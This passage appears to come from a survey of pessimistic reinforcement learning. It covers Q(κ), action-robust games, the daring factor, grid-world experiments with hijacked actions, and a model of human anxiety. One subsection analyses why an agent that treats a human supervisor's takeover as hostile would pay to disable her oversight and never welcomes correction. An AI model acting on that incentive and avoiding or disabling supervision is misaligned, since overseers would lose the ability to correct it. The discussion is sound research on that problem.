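With γ = 0.95, κ = 0.01 and the ledge's gap of 110, the limit is 20.9. The value of choosing the ledge falls by only 2.94, from 8.57 to 5.64. The limit is much higher than the drop because it allows for a gap of 110 at every step forever, while the agent has only three dangerous choices. Without discounting, the same reasoning limits the drop to κD for each of those choices, or 3.3 in all, and the actual drop is 3.27.

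The limit also applies to how much return the agent can lose through needless caution. Suppose the agent acts on Qκ but never loses control. It takes its best action at every step, whereas Qκ is calculated for a mixture of the best and the worst, so the agent's average return is at least as high as Qκ. Since Qκ is at most γκD/(1 − γ) below the optimum, the agent can't lose more than that. At κ = 0.02 on the undiscounted ledge, the limit is 6.6, and the agent loses 5 by taking the road.

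The cap is less reassuring in problems with real catastrophes, because D grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the worst action lowers the return by 10,000, then κ = 0.001 and γ = 0.95 give a cap of 190, which may be more than the whole task is worth.

### A game with the same solution

In the methods of Gaskett and of Klima and colleagues, the attacker exists only inside the value calculation. Tessler and colleagues (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, began with an actual game. The agent chooses a policy π and an adversary chooses a policy π̄. At each step the environment carries out an action from π with probability 1 − κ and an action from π̄ with probability κ. (They write α for this probability.) The agent wants the highest expected return against the most damaging adversary. The value of a state in this game is

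V(s) = max over π of min over π̄ of Σₐ [ (1 − κ) π(a|s) + κ π̄(a|s) ] Q(s,a)

where Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′). The sum splits into two parts. The first contains only π, and the agent makes it as large as possible by putting all its probability on the action with the highest Q. The second contains only π̄, and the adversary makes it as small as possible with the action that has the lowest Q. What remains is (1 − κ) maxₐ Q(s,a) + κ minₐ Q(s,a). The game and Q(κ) have the same Bellman equation, and since that equation has only one solution, they have the same action values.

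Neither player gains by randomizing, because only one of them acts at each step. It makes no difference whether the adversary knows what the agent would have done. In rock, paper, scissors, by contrast, an opponent's best reply depends on what the agent is doing at that moment, so minimax-Q has to search for a mixed strategy.

The game and Q(κ) still differ in one way, because the adversary may override the action the agent is choosing now, while Q(s,a) assumes that a is carried out. For κ below 1, this doesn't affect which action the agent should choose, because its choice matters only when it keeps control. At κ = 1, the agent never acts in the game and so has no reason to prefer any action, but Q(κ) still ranks its current actions as if the agent controlled this one step.

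This equivalence means that if the agent loses control with probability κ at each step, independently of earlier steps, its average return will be at least the value that Qκ predicts, whatever the other controller does. A random fault or a clumsy attacker would do less damage than the adversary. The guarantee also holds for lower failure rates, because an adversary that gets control more often could sometimes choose the agent's own action. Unlike Heger's guarantee, which covers the worst single run but assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, this one allows for mistakes but covers only the average return. At κ = 0.01, an agent that takes the ledge will average at least 6.73, even though about 3% of its crossings may end in a fall.

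### Pessimism and the length of a step

Because κ applies at every step, its effect depends on how many steps the designer divides the task into. Suppose the designer redraws the ledge with six half-length squares instead of three, to give the agent finer control. The ledge is no more dangerous than before, but if κ stays at 0.01, the value of choosing it falls from 6.73 to −100 + 110 × 0.99⁶ = 3.56, and the agent now takes the road.

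To leave the total risk unchanged, the probability of keeping control through two half-steps must equal that of keeping it through one full step: (1 − κ′)² = 1 − κ, so κ′ = 1 − √(1 − κ). For κ = 0.01, this gives κ′ ≈ 0.00501, and the ledge is again worth 6.73. If there is discounting, γ similarly becomes √γ.

The correction matters most for controllers that make many decisions. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second makes 300 choices in half a minute. Setting κ = 0.01 implies a 95% chance that it will lose control at least once in that time. If the designer expects one loss of control an hour, κ should be about 0.00003. Starting from an hourly rate and converting it to a probability per step is safer than picking a κ that looks small.

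Large values of κ also shrink the influence of distant rewards. A reward that comes after n more choices is weighted by (1 − κ)ⁿ, in addition to ordinary discounting. With κ = 0.5 and ten choices, the weight is less than 0.001. This fits Gaskett's finding, reported by García and Fernández, that his method at β = 0.5 was about as pessimistic as Heger's Q̂-learning, although its agent did sometimes reach the goal.

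Adjusting κ fully corrects the ledge example because a single bad action causes all the harm there. In other problems, the harm builds up over several actions. If a robot is one full step from an edge, an attacker moving it in full steps needs to seize control only once, which has a probability of 0.01. With half-steps, the attacker needs to seize control twice in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 40,000 when κ′ = 0.00501. The same robot looks far safer with finer steps because the method assumes that who has control is decided afresh at every step, whereas a jammed steering wheel stays jammed. To model a lasting fault, the designer has to record who is in control as part of the state, which requires the larger table that Klima and colleagues wanted to avoid.

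### Options the agent would never use

Under softened pessimism, an extra option can make a state worse and so reverse a choice between two routes. This can't happen in Q-learning, because the agent can ignore the option. At κ = 0.02, the ledge is worth 3.53 and the road 5, so the agent takes the road. Suppose the agent then gets a choice halfway along the road between going on to collect 5 and driving into a ditch for −100. The road is now worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.90, so the agent switches to the ledge, even though the ledge is as dangerous as before and the agent would never choose the ditch.

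Whether this is a flaw depends on what the ditch represents. If a steering fault could actually put the vehicle in the ditch 2% of the time, the road has become more dangerous and the agent is right to change its choice. The same sensitivity leads the agent to build the railing from the previous section, which reduces the return by 2 and makes stepping off impossible. The railing has no benefit under Q-learning, but when κ is above about 0.006, the ledge with the railing has a higher value, 8, than the open one.

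The minimum is taken over a list of actions that depends partly on how the designer writes the problem down. A robot's command set may include an instruction to erase its own memory. No mechanical fault would trigger that instruction, but its low value still determines the minimum in every state. The result also depends on how bad the worst action is. If the penalty for the ditch were 10,000, the road's value would be −195.

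One remedy is to replace the attacker with a controller that can produce only the actions a fault could cause, as the general form of the κ-operator permits. A controller that picks from all actions at random is less satisfactory, because its average depends on how many actions are listed. With 2% random actions, the road with the ditch is worth 3.95 if the only options are to go on and to swerve. Splitting "go on" into nine slightly different speeds that all earn 5 raises that value to 4.79, although the vehicle hasn't changed and the minimum over the actions stays the same.

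### Takeovers by a benign supervisor

A human supervisor may take control from an agent to prevent a mistake. An agent that uses the minimum action value for every loss of control treats that supervisor as an attacker who will choose the worst action.

Suppose an agent at a bridge can cross for a reward of 10, stop for 0, or jump off for −100. A supervisor takes control 10% of the time and always stops the agent. The agent can instead take an unsupervised road for a reward of 5. If it models every takeover as hostile, with κ = 0.1, the bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it takes the road. If it could switch off the supervisor's control and cross the bridge for 10, it would give up as much as 5 points of reward to do so.

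The general form allows a more accurate model. If the supervisor is modelled as a separate controller that always stops, the bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and the agent chooses it. The designer can also keep some protection against real faults. If the supervisor is in control 10% of the time, a hostile fault 1% of the time and the agent the remaining 89%, the bridge is worth 0.89 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.9, still better than the road.

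This weakens the agent's reason to avoid supervision but doesn't eliminate it. In the simpler case, the bridge would be worth 10 without the supervisor, so the agent would still give up as much as 1 point to be rid of her. No choice of controller can give the agent a reason to welcome an override, because the formula scores the supervisor's action with the agent's own values, and no action scores higher than the agent's best one. The agent is at best indifferent, when the supervisor does what the agent would have done anyway. If the supervisor steps in because the agent's values are wrong, those values won't reflect the benefit until they change.

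The incentive also depends on whether the agent can influence the probability of a takeover. In the simplest version of Q(κ), κ is the same in every state, so the agent can't make a takeover less likely. It can still prefer states in which a takeover makes little difference, which are states where a supervisor has little power to correct it. If the probability varies with the state, the agent also has a reason to go where nobody can interfere. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some ordinary learning algorithms ignore changes to their actions, while others make some effort to avoid changes that reduce their reward.

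### The daring factor

An agent can also learn an average value and a worst-case value separately, then combine them. Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, did this with a mechanism inspired by fear. They were concerned with actions that usually turn out well but occasionally do serious harm, such as eating a mushroom that might be poisonous. A Q-learning agent keeps choosing such an action as long as its average value is good.

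Their agent keeps two tables. One holds ordinary Q-learning values. The other, Q_worst, holds the worst results so far and follows essentially the same rule as Heger's Q̂-learning. The agent then chooses actions by

Q_fear(s,a) = β Q(s,a) + (1 − β) Q_worst(s,a)

but only where Q_worst is at or below a threshold that the designer sets. Above the threshold, it uses the ordinary value alone. They call β the daring factor. It weights the average result, so a high β means a bold agent, whereas in Gaskett's method a high β means a cautious one.

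The test used a simulated agent in a text-based role-playing game. The agent has to control its hunger, thirst and weakness by finding food, water and medicine. It can also drink an elixir, which reduces all three needs to zero 95% of the time and raises each of them by 4 units the other 5%. The reward is the change in the agent's wellbeing, so it is −12 when the elixir raises the needs. The agent learned for 45,000 steps and then acted on its learned values for another 30,000, while the daring factor fell in stages.

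| Daring factor β, for 5,000 steps each | Times the agent drank the elixir | Poisonings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.8, the agent already preferred food when hungry. It still sometimes drank the elixir when thirsty, because the values of water and elixir were then very close. At 0.7 and below, it stopped drinking the elixir altogether. It also stopped going to the room where the elixir was, because the low value had spread to the actions that led there.

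The table comes from a single run, and Malfaz and Salichs set the threshold after several experiments at −12, exactly the penalty for a poisoning. The result therefore shows that the mechanism can stop a risky habit, but not that the agent is better off without it. The elixir was good on average, and Malfaz and Salichs note that the bold agent's average wellbeing was very high. In *An autonomous social robot in fear*, Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2013) later used fear as one of the motivations that guide a physical robot's behaviour.

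Since β plays no part in learning, the designer can change it without retraining, which isn't possible with κ. The weight is also applied only once, so dividing a task into more steps doesn't compound its effect. But Q is calculated as if the agent will later choose the actions that are best on average, and Q_worst as if it will choose those that are best in the worst case. The agent actually chooses by the mixture of the two. Q_fear is therefore not the expected return of any single policy, and the guarantees for Q̂ and Qκ don't apply to it.

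The action's value jumps at the threshold. With β = 0.7 and the threshold at −12, an action with an average value of 10 and a worst result of −11.9 keeps its value of 10. If the worst result is −12.1, the value drops to 3.37.

The daring factor β and κ respond to different dangers. The open ledge has no randomness, so its worst result under good play is 10 and β has no effect. On the ledge with the railing and a 1% chance of failure, the average result is 8.9 and the worst is −100. The agent crosses if β is above about 0.964 and otherwise takes the road. At β = 0.95 it would refuse to cross even if the chance of failure were one in a million, because the second table records that a failure has happened but not how often. An agent using Q(κ) would cross the railed ledge at any κ.

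## Experiments with agents that expect bad or hostile actions

Gaskett tested pessimistic learning in 2003, in a cliff world where moves sometimes go astray by chance. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, his agent chose actions greedily, and he found Heger's Q̂-learning extremely pessimistic, much as one would expect from the slippery version of cliff walking. Gaskett's own rule was about as cautious as Q̂-learning when it gave the worst action a weight of 0.5. Later experiments mostly used much smaller weights for the worst action.

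### Cliff walking with random and hostile moves

Klima and colleagues compared Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) with Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA in cliff walking. They repeated an experiment by van Seijen and colleagues and added attacks to it. All five methods explored at a fixed rate of ε = 0.1, and the two κ methods planned for κ = 0.1.

Klima and colleagues measured the average return per episode while the agent was still learning and exploring. They averaged over the first 100 episodes in each of 300 runs for early performance, and over 100,000 episodes in each of 10 runs for converged performance. They tried a range of learning rates and gave 95% confidence intervals.

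The comparison had three conditions. In the first, the environment carried out every action the agent chose. In the second, a random action replaced the agent's choice 10% of the time, to model random failures. In the third, an attacker replaced the agent's choice 10% of the time with the action that had the lowest value in the agent's own table.

A calculation shows how much these conditions differ for an agent on the edge route, where eleven of the thirteen moves start next to the cliff.

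| Condition, with ε = 0.1 | Chance of falling on each exposed move | Share of attempts that end in a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's choices always carried out | 2.5% | 24% |
| Random action 10% of the time | 4.75% | 41% |
| Attack 10% of the time | 12.25% | 76% |

In the experiment, returns fell in the same order, from the deterministic condition to the one with attacks. The κ methods had the best early performance in all three conditions, and their lead was clearest under attack. After converging, they beat Q-learning and SARSA, but Klima and colleagues claim only that the κ methods did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

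The deterministic condition had no attacks, so the early lead there seems to come from learning sooner to avoid the edge. Suppose all entries start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent's first step off an edge square has just lowered the entry for that step to −50. The next time the agent enters the square from its left-hand neighbour, it updates the entry for the move that took it there. In Q-learning this entry falls to −0.5, because the best action in the new square still has a value of 0. It falls to about −1.1 in Expected SARSA, which gives the fatal step a weight of 2.5%, and to −3 in Q(κ) with κ = 0.1. One fall therefore lowers the value of the approach much more under Q(κ), so the agent keeps away from the edge sooner, which is useful while 10% of its own moves are random.

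### Why Expected SARSA nearly keeps up

Klima and colleagues also tested the methods after training. They trained each for 100,000 episodes in the deterministic environment, with exploration and learning rates of 0.1, then ran 50,000 test episodes with attacks. The probability of an attack at each step ranged from 0.001 to 0.2, and they set κ to the true probability each time. In cliff walking, the κ methods compared well with the others, but Expected SARSA or SARSA did about as well over parts of the range. They attributed this to the small number of safe, high-return routes in the grid.

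The grid has only three useful routes, along the edge, middle and top rows above the cliff, which take 13, 15 and 17 moves respectively. With an attack probability of 0.001, the edge route loses about 14.2 points per episode on average and the middle route about 15.1. At 0.01, the edge route loses about 25 and the middle route about 16. Across the range of probabilities that Klima and colleagues tested, the best route changes only twice, from the edge to the middle row at about 0.002 and from the middle to the top row between 0.04 and 0.05.

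Expected SARSA leaves the edge even though it does not model attacks. It allows a 2.5% chance for each particular wrong move, which is more than ten times the level at which the edge stops being worthwhile, and that margin also protects it against an attacker. Q-learning stays on the edge, where an attack probability of 0.1 would cause more than two falls per completed episode.

No method can avoid all the damage, because the start square is next to the cliff. If an attacker takes control there 10% of the time, the agent loses about 11 points per episode before it leaves the start square. At 20%, it loses 25 points. This loss doesn't depend on the route the agent has learned, so it is the same for every method and makes the differences between the cautious methods look smaller.

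These results are weak evidence for the κ formula itself. They support the broader claim that some allowance for later mistakes is much better than none. Exploration can provide this allowance by accident, but the amount depends on the exploration rate. With ε = 0.004, Expected SARSA would have given each particular wrong move a probability of 0.1%, and the agent would have stayed on the edge. With κ, the designer can set the expected rate of failure separately from the exploration rate.

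### Two agents and a field of puddles

In *Learning robust policies when losing control*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues had earlier used a task with more routes. Two agents jointly steer through a 10 × 10 grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. One can stay or move right, and the other can stay or move down, so together they can also move diagonally. They lose 1 point for each step and 1,000 for stepping into a puddle, which also ends the episode.

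An attack changes only one agent's half of the move. For example, if the agents intend to move diagonally, the attacker can make them move right or down instead, but cannot make them stay where they are.

Q(κ) learned longer routes as κ increased, with reported path lengths of 10 for κ = 0, 13 for κ = 0.01, 15 for κ = 0.1 and 16 for κ = 0.3. Even at high κ, the agents passed close to puddles on their left because they cannot move left. They kept their distance only from puddles they could still be pushed into. The κ formula should produce this selective caution, which a simple penalty for being near a puddle would not have produced.

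Klima and colleagues trained the methods for 50,000 episodes, then ran them for 50,000 episodes with attacks, and averaged the results over 100 trials. The attack probabilities ranged from 0.001 to 0.9. Q(κ) had the highest average reward, and Expected SARSA(κ) also beat Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA.

At an attack probability of 0.001, Q(κ) stepped into puddles more often than some of the other methods but had a better average reward. The penalty for a puddle is 1,000, so one step beside a puddle lowers the reward by at most 1 point on average, and a two-move detour to avoid that step loses more reward than it saves. Someone who cares only about the number of accidents would prefer one of the more cautious methods, which had fewer accidents but took longer routes. A designer who wants fewer accidents than would result from maximizing average reward has to raise the penalty or deliberately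 overstate κ.

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018), in *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*, then gave the agents more freedom. On a 6 × 6 grid, one agent could stay, move up or move down, and the other could stay, move left, move right or jump two squares to the right. The penalty was still 1,000. The agents trained for 200,000 episodes without attacks and were tested for 50,000 episodes with attacks.

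Here Q-learning found a path of length 6. With κ = 0.001 and κ = 0.01, Q(κ) found paths of the same length that stayed further from the puddles. With κ = 0.1, it found a longer path, of length 8. Q-learning gives two routes of equal length the same value, even if one runs beside three puddles and the other beside none, so its choice between them is arbitrary. Any κ above zero breaks the tie in favour of the safer route.

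The 2019 experiments used this pair of action sets again, with a penalty of 100. In the tests with attacks after training, Klima and colleagues found that both κ methods clearly beat the others in this puddle world, and that Q(κ) was best across the whole range from 0.001 to 0.2. At 0.001, its route was again as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. This is the strongest result for softened pessimism in these experiments. Part of it comes from choosing the safer of equally short routes, which would be useful even if the designer thought attacks were very unlikely.

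Q(κ)'s advantage over Expected SARSA(κ) is also consistent with their formulas. An agent trained with Expected SARSA(κ) gives up some reward to guard against its own exploratory mistakes, even if it stops exploring after training. Q(κ) guards only against attacks, which matches a test without exploration exactly.

### Agents that cannot communicate

In most of these tests, the agents share one table of values and agree on each joint move. Klima and colleagues also tried a version without communication, in which each agent keeps its own table and predicts that its partner will take the action the partner has taken most often in that state. An agent can't plan for attacks on its partner because it doesn't know the partner's values, so it plans only for attacks on itself, which are half of the total, and gives them weight κ/2.

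With κ = 0.1, each agent prepares for a 5% chance of losing control of its own half of the move, but not for the 5% chance that its partner loses control of the other half. Suppose one agent is moving right, with a puddle just below. An attack on its partner would push both of them down into the puddle, but the agent's values do not account for this danger.

Q(κ) still did much better than Q-learning in this version. Expected SARSA(κ) did at least as well as Expected SARSA and much better than SARSA, which was unstable and often failed to reach the goal. Klima and colleagues also plotted only SARSA's best runs, roughly a quarter of the total, and even these fell short of the κ methods. Beating SARSA here means little, because its frequent failures make it a poor baseline.

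### Planning for the wrong attack rate

Designers rarely know how often a system will fail, so all three papers include tests in which the agent plans for one attack rate and faces a different one. The two papers from 2018 give the clearest limits for agents that communicate.

| Task | κ used in training | Attack probabilities at which Q(κ) beat Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA |
|---|---|---|
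| 10 × 10 grid | 0.01 | Up to 0.05 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.01 | Up to 0.05 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.1 | 0.1 and above |

Klima and colleagues conclude that the methods tolerate inaccurate estimates of the attack rate within some bounds. The bounds are uneven. An agent that planned for an attack rate of 0.01 still outperformed the other methods when attacks were five times as frequent, but one that planned for 0.1 no longer beat every other method when the actual rate was 0.05.

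This is compatible with the ledge example, where it was safer to round κ up than down, because an agent that loses first place can still lose very little reward. On the 6 × 6 grid, the agent that plans for κ = 0.1 takes a path of length 8 instead of 6, so it loses about 2 points per episode when there are no attacks. Stepping in one extra puddle loses 1,000 points, so an agent that underestimates the attack rate loses as much with only one additional accident in 500 episodes. The comparison with other methods shows when a given κ is the best choice available, but whether to round up or down depends on how much the agent loses when κ is wrong.

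Without communication, both κ methods performed about as well as Expected SARSA when planning for κ = 0.01, and clearly better than Q-learning and SARSA. With κ = 0.1, Expected SARSA(κ) did better than all three standard methods.

In the 2019 version of this test, Klima and colleagues fixed κ at 0.1 and varied the true probability over fairly high values around it. The κ methods beat all the others in the puddle world and performed about as well as SARSA in cliff walking.

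The cliff-walking half of that test was very unlikely to fail. The top row is the best route for any attack probability above about 0.05, and an agent with κ = 0.1 has already learned that route. Its estimate of the attack rate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction with almost no effect on its behaviour. Even if attacks never came, it would lose only 4 points, because the top row is longer than the edge. A task with more routes, or with a safe option that loses more reward, would be a harder test. On the original ledge, the choice changes at κ = 0.0154, and a small error near that point makes the agent choose wrongly.

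### Slower learning and many accidents

A 2018 test of learning speed on the 10 × 10 grid qualifies the good early results in cliff walking. Klima and colleagues trained each method for 1,000 to 10,000 episodes and then tested what it had learned against attacks with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1. Q-learning and Q(κ) converged more slowly than SARSA, Expected SARSA and Expected SARSA(κ), although the two κ methods performed best in the end.

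The two experiments measured different things. In cliff walking, early performance was the reward collected during the first 100 episodes, when avoiding the edge at once is a large advantage. On the puddle grid, Klima and colleagues stopped the training and measured how well the resulting policy performed under attack. Performing well there requires accurate values over much more of the grid. The cliff-walking result is somewhat encouraging for a designer who wants fewer accidents early in training. For one who has to deploy the agent after a short training period, the puddle result is more relevant, and it suggests that Expected SARSA(κ) is the better choice.

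Both tests used small value tables. The 10 × 10 grid has 100 squares and 4 joint actions, so one table holds 400 entries. The 6 × 6 grid has 36 squares and 12 joint actions, so one table holds 432. The agents could therefore try every action in every square many times.

Learning what the bad actions do also takes many accidents. In the deterministic cliff-walking runs, an agent with a 10% exploration rate steps from the start square into the cliff about once every 37 episodes. That alone causes more than 2,500 falls in 100,000 episodes. A Q-learning agent on the edge route falls about 32,000 times. On a real power grid, these accidents would be the failures that motivated the research, so the agent would need a simulation that accurately models the consequences of each bad action.

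### What the baselines were not told

In the tests after training, the κ methods were given two pieces of information that the other methods lacked: how often attacks would occur, and that each attack would be the worst available action. Q-learning trained without attacks, so it could not learn to handle them. The κ methods' advantage over Q-learning therefore reflects this extra information as much as the merits of their formula.

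A fairer baseline would be ordinary Q-learning in a simulator that includes attacks, where each state records who is in control and the attacker also learns, so that it can find the worst action. Klima and colleagues accept that losing control can be modeled this way, as a new Markov game, but argue that their method gains from using the fact that the attacker and agent have the same actions. This is plausible, but none of the three papers reports a comparison that shows how much experience the shared table saves.

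The papers compare κ methods only with learners that make no deliberate allowance for attacks. They do not test other kinds of caution, such as Minimax-Q, Heger's Q̂-learning or a larger penalty for the cliff. A larger penalty would be the easiest of these to try. It would not make Q-learning more cautious in a deterministic grid, but it would affect Expected SARSA. An experimenter could tune the penalty or the exploration rate until Expected SARSA was as cautious as the κ methods.

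In the condition with 10% attacks during training, which method looks better can also depend on which action the learner records. Suppose the agent chooses "up" and the attacker moves it down into the cliff. If the learner records the action as "up", the attack is treated as part of the environment's randomness, and even Q-learning's values will include it. Q(κ) will then count attacks twice, once through the recorded results and once through κ. If the learner records the action as "down", Q-learning's values will not include the attack, and Q(κ) will count it once. Anyone who repeats the experiment needs to choose which action to record before training starts.

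### Neural networks and simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues applied the idea to continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints. They trained neural networks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use for walking and swimming robots. They studied both the probabilistic game, in which an adversary's action occasionally replaces the agent's, and a noisy game, in which the adversary shifts every action a little.

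Probabilistic and noisy adversaries can affect an agent differently even when the average disturbance is the same. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the agent chooses 0.5, and the adversary always chooses −1. With a weight of 0.1, the probabilistic adversary replaces the command with −1 on a tenth of all steps and leaves it unchanged on the rest. The noisy adversary changes every command to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. The average command is 0.35 in both cases. If the robot drops its load whenever the command is negative, it will do so only under the probabilistic adversary. If it needs a command of at least 0.4 to keep moving, the noisy adversary stops it altogether, while the probabilistic one stops it only occasionally. Training against replaced actions is therefore better suited to preparing for sudden jolts, and training against shifted actions to preparing for a weak or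 badly calibrated motor.

Tessler and colleagues reported that this training made the robots' policies more robust and also improved performance when there were no disturbances. They suggest that it acts as a form of regularisation, which stops a network from fitting the details of its training too closely.

This gain couldn't occur with a fully learned table, because without attacks or exploration, the policy that Q-learning converges to is already the best possible, and pessimism can at best match it. A neural network trained for a limited time usually falls short of the best policy, so it can still improve. The adversary may help by making the policy less dependent on perfect execution, but it also pushes the robot into situations it would otherwise have missed, and that extra experience could account for some of the gain. Ordinary training with random disturbances of the same size would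 help to separate these explanations. In either case, the finding is about how networks learn and isn't evidence that pessimistic values are more accurate.

### Attackers built from the agent's own values

Because the attacker in Klima and colleagues' experiments relies on the agent's own table, each method faces a different opponent.

In the middle row of the cliff-walking grid, for example, moving down has the same value as moving right in a Q-learning table, because the shortest way to the goal leads down to the edge. Moving left and moving up have the lowest values because they waste time, so an attacker using this table would never push the agent towards the cliff from the middle row. In a Q(κ) table with κ = 0.1, moving down has a low value because a further attack could then cause a fall, so the attacker takes the agent to the edge. The more cautious agent therefore trains, and is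 tested, against the more dangerous attacker. An experimenter could remove this difference by testing every method against the same attacker, one that, like Littman's challengers, works out the most damaging actions for the policy being tested.

An attacker is limited by the information in the table it uses. It may overlook a disastrous action that the agent has never tried, and the agent then looks safe in the test only because the danger hasn't been discovered.

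*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) applies the same design to attacks on an agent's sensors. The attacker changes which state the agent observes, within a limited distance of the true state, but does not directly change the agent's actions. The agent considers every state it might be in and picks the action whose lowest value across those states is highest. The attacker chooses the false observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest value in the true state.

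Suppose a robot reaches one of two similar doors. Going through is worth 10 at one door and −100 at the other, and waiting is worth 0 at both. If an attacker can make either door look like the other, going through has a worst value of −100, so the robot waits at both doors, giving up 10 points at the good one to avoid losing 100 at the bad one. Pessimism about actions would not have protected it, because the robot would have carried out the action it chose. Robustness to hijacked actions and to false observations therefore need separate tests.

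Real intruders often have goals other than making the agent fail. A thief who takes over a delivery robot wants the parcel, and may drive the robot more carefully than its owner would. Klima and colleagues describe a more general method for such cases, with a separate table of action values for each possible controller. The agent learns all the tables from its own experience, weighting each update by how likely the other controller would be to take the same action, compared with the agent. If the thief would certainly turn left and the agent turns left on only 2.5% of its visits, each left turn gets a weight of 40 in the thief's table. Weights this large make learning erratic, and the experiments use only the simpler version, with an attacker that minimises the agent's own values.

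The attacks in these grids are also brief, because a new random draw at each step decides who is in control. The 2019 paper proposes, as future work, treating an attack as a "malicious" option, a course of action with its own rules for when it starts and stops. An agent trained this way could learn to avoid places where ten seconds without control would be fatal, even if a single bad step there does no harm.

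## The same value function as a model of human anxiety

Gaskett meant the formula for machines that may lose control of their actions. *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* (Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw, 2020) applies it to people who wrongly expect to lose control. In this model, an anxious person makes the best available choice at every step but believes she will choose badly later. The paper uses w for the weight on the best action, so w = 1 − κ, and w = 0 is full pessimism.

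### Why avoidable danger should not be frightening

People with various anxiety disorders overestimate how likely and how severe threats are. Their fear spreads to places, events and thoughts further and further from the original threat, and they avoid situations long before any danger could arise. Zorowitz and colleagues find this puzzling from the standpoint of decision theory. Cars can kill pedestrians, but someone who reliably obeys traffic signals gains almost no extra safety by staying indoors. If she can avoid a danger later, she doesn't need to avoid it now. Someone who stays indoors because of the traffic therefore seems to expect that she will fail to avoid the cars when she reaches the road.

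The maximum in the Bellman equation likewise lets rewards raise the values of earlier states but keeps avoidable harms from lowering them. This is why Q-learning valued the ledge at 10.

A person's fear does not necessarily mean that she doubts herself. She might also stay at home because she overestimates how many drivers ignore red lights, or because she gives a fatal accident more weight than its probability. But there is clinical evidence for a link with self-doubt. In *Self-Efficacy Effects on Symptom Experiences in Daily Life and Early Treatment Success*, anxiety patients who started with less belief in their ability to cope were more likely to avoid things in daily life. Each additional point of self-efficacy was associated with roughly half the odds of avoidance (odds ratio 0.53). This fits the model but does not show that patients make decisions the way the formula describes.

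### How fear spreads backwards

The main simulation uses an open grid with no randomness. One square gives a reward of 10, another gives −10, and reaching either ends the episode. Zorowitz and colleagues calculated the values for w = 1, 0.5 and 0, with a discount factor of 0.95. At w = 1, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, even those beside it. At w = 0.5, negative value spread outwards from the harmful square. At w = 0, it spread further, and the agent took a more roundabout path to stay away from the harmful square.

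The arithmetic is easy to follow in a corridor with the same rewards, where five squares separate the threat at one end from the reward at the other and the agent can move one square in either direction.

| Square, counted from the threat | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | −6.46 | −10 |
| 2 | 8.57 | −3.07 | −9.5 |
| 3 | 9.03 | 0 | −9.03 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 3.07 | −8.57 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.46 | −8.15 |

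At w = 0.5, the value of square 1 is the average of the values of its two moves. Stepping into the threat is worth −10 and stepping away is worth 0.95 × −3.07 = −2.91, so the average is −6.46. Square 2 is in no immediate danger, but one of its moves leads to square 1, so it takes on part of that negative value. At w = 0, even the square next to the reward has a negative value.

The agent in the corridor still walks towards the reward at all three settings, because that is also the way out of danger. Pessimism changes how threatening each square seems but not what the agent does. In the open grid, the agent can also escape sideways, so pessimism changes its behaviour too.

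Taken literally, w = 0.5 describes a person who expects to make the worst possible choice half the time. The effect of κ depends on how many steps the modeller divides a task into, so 0.5 is best read as an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's self-doubt.

### Why fear may outlast the false belief

Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that the spread of negative value may partly explain why avoidance is so hard to unlearn and why anxiety often returns after treatment. Once many earlier situations have acquired negative values, correcting them all takes a lot of learning, even if the person no longer holds the belief that caused them.

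Suppose someone has learned the values of the ledge with κ = 0.05, so choosing the ledge is worth −5.69 to her. In therapy, she becomes convinced that she will not step off. If she recalculates the values from what she knows about the ledge, the value of choosing it immediately becomes 10. But if she relies on stored values, as a Q-learning agent does, the ledge is still worth −5.69 and the road 5, so she takes the road and never has the experience that would correct the ledge's value.

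Her therapist could persuade her to cross anyway. Even with a learning rate of 1, the first safe crossing raises the stored value of choosing the ledge only to −0.73, because the values of the later squares are also out of date. The second raises it to 4.5, which still leaves her preferring the road, and the third raises it to 10.

As under full pessimism, safe crossings alone would not help if she kept expecting to step off. In real life, success presumably makes people more confident, so to describe a course of treatment, the model would need a rule for how w changes with experience.

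Almost half of people ever diagnosed with depression have also been diagnosed with an anxiety disorder, and one proposal is that anxiety often comes first. Zorowitz and colleagues used a similar grid to simulate how anxiety might lead to depression, looking at the values early in learning. With w = 1, positive value spread from the reward. With w = 0.6, negative value spread from the threat until the agent expected no reward and stopped acting, which they compare to the lack of energy in depression. Their calculation updated every square at each step, so it can suggest the order of events but not how long they take. The overlap in diagnoses could also come from a shared cause of anxiety and depression.

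### Balloons, losses and free choices

Zorowitz and colleagues then applied the model to psychology laboratory tasks. They set w by hand and compared the direction of the results with published findings. A match therefore shows that the model can produce a pattern, but not that it explains any particular person's choices.

In the balloon analogue risk task, players earn money each time they pump a virtual balloon, but a pump may burst it and lose them that balloon's earnings. They can cash out at any time. The simulated version had 20 states, 1 point per pump and no discounting. The risk of bursting was centred on the 16th pump for low-risk balloons and the 8th for high-risk ones. Agents with w = 0.6 cashed out earlier than agents with w = 1, and those with w = 0.2 earlier still.

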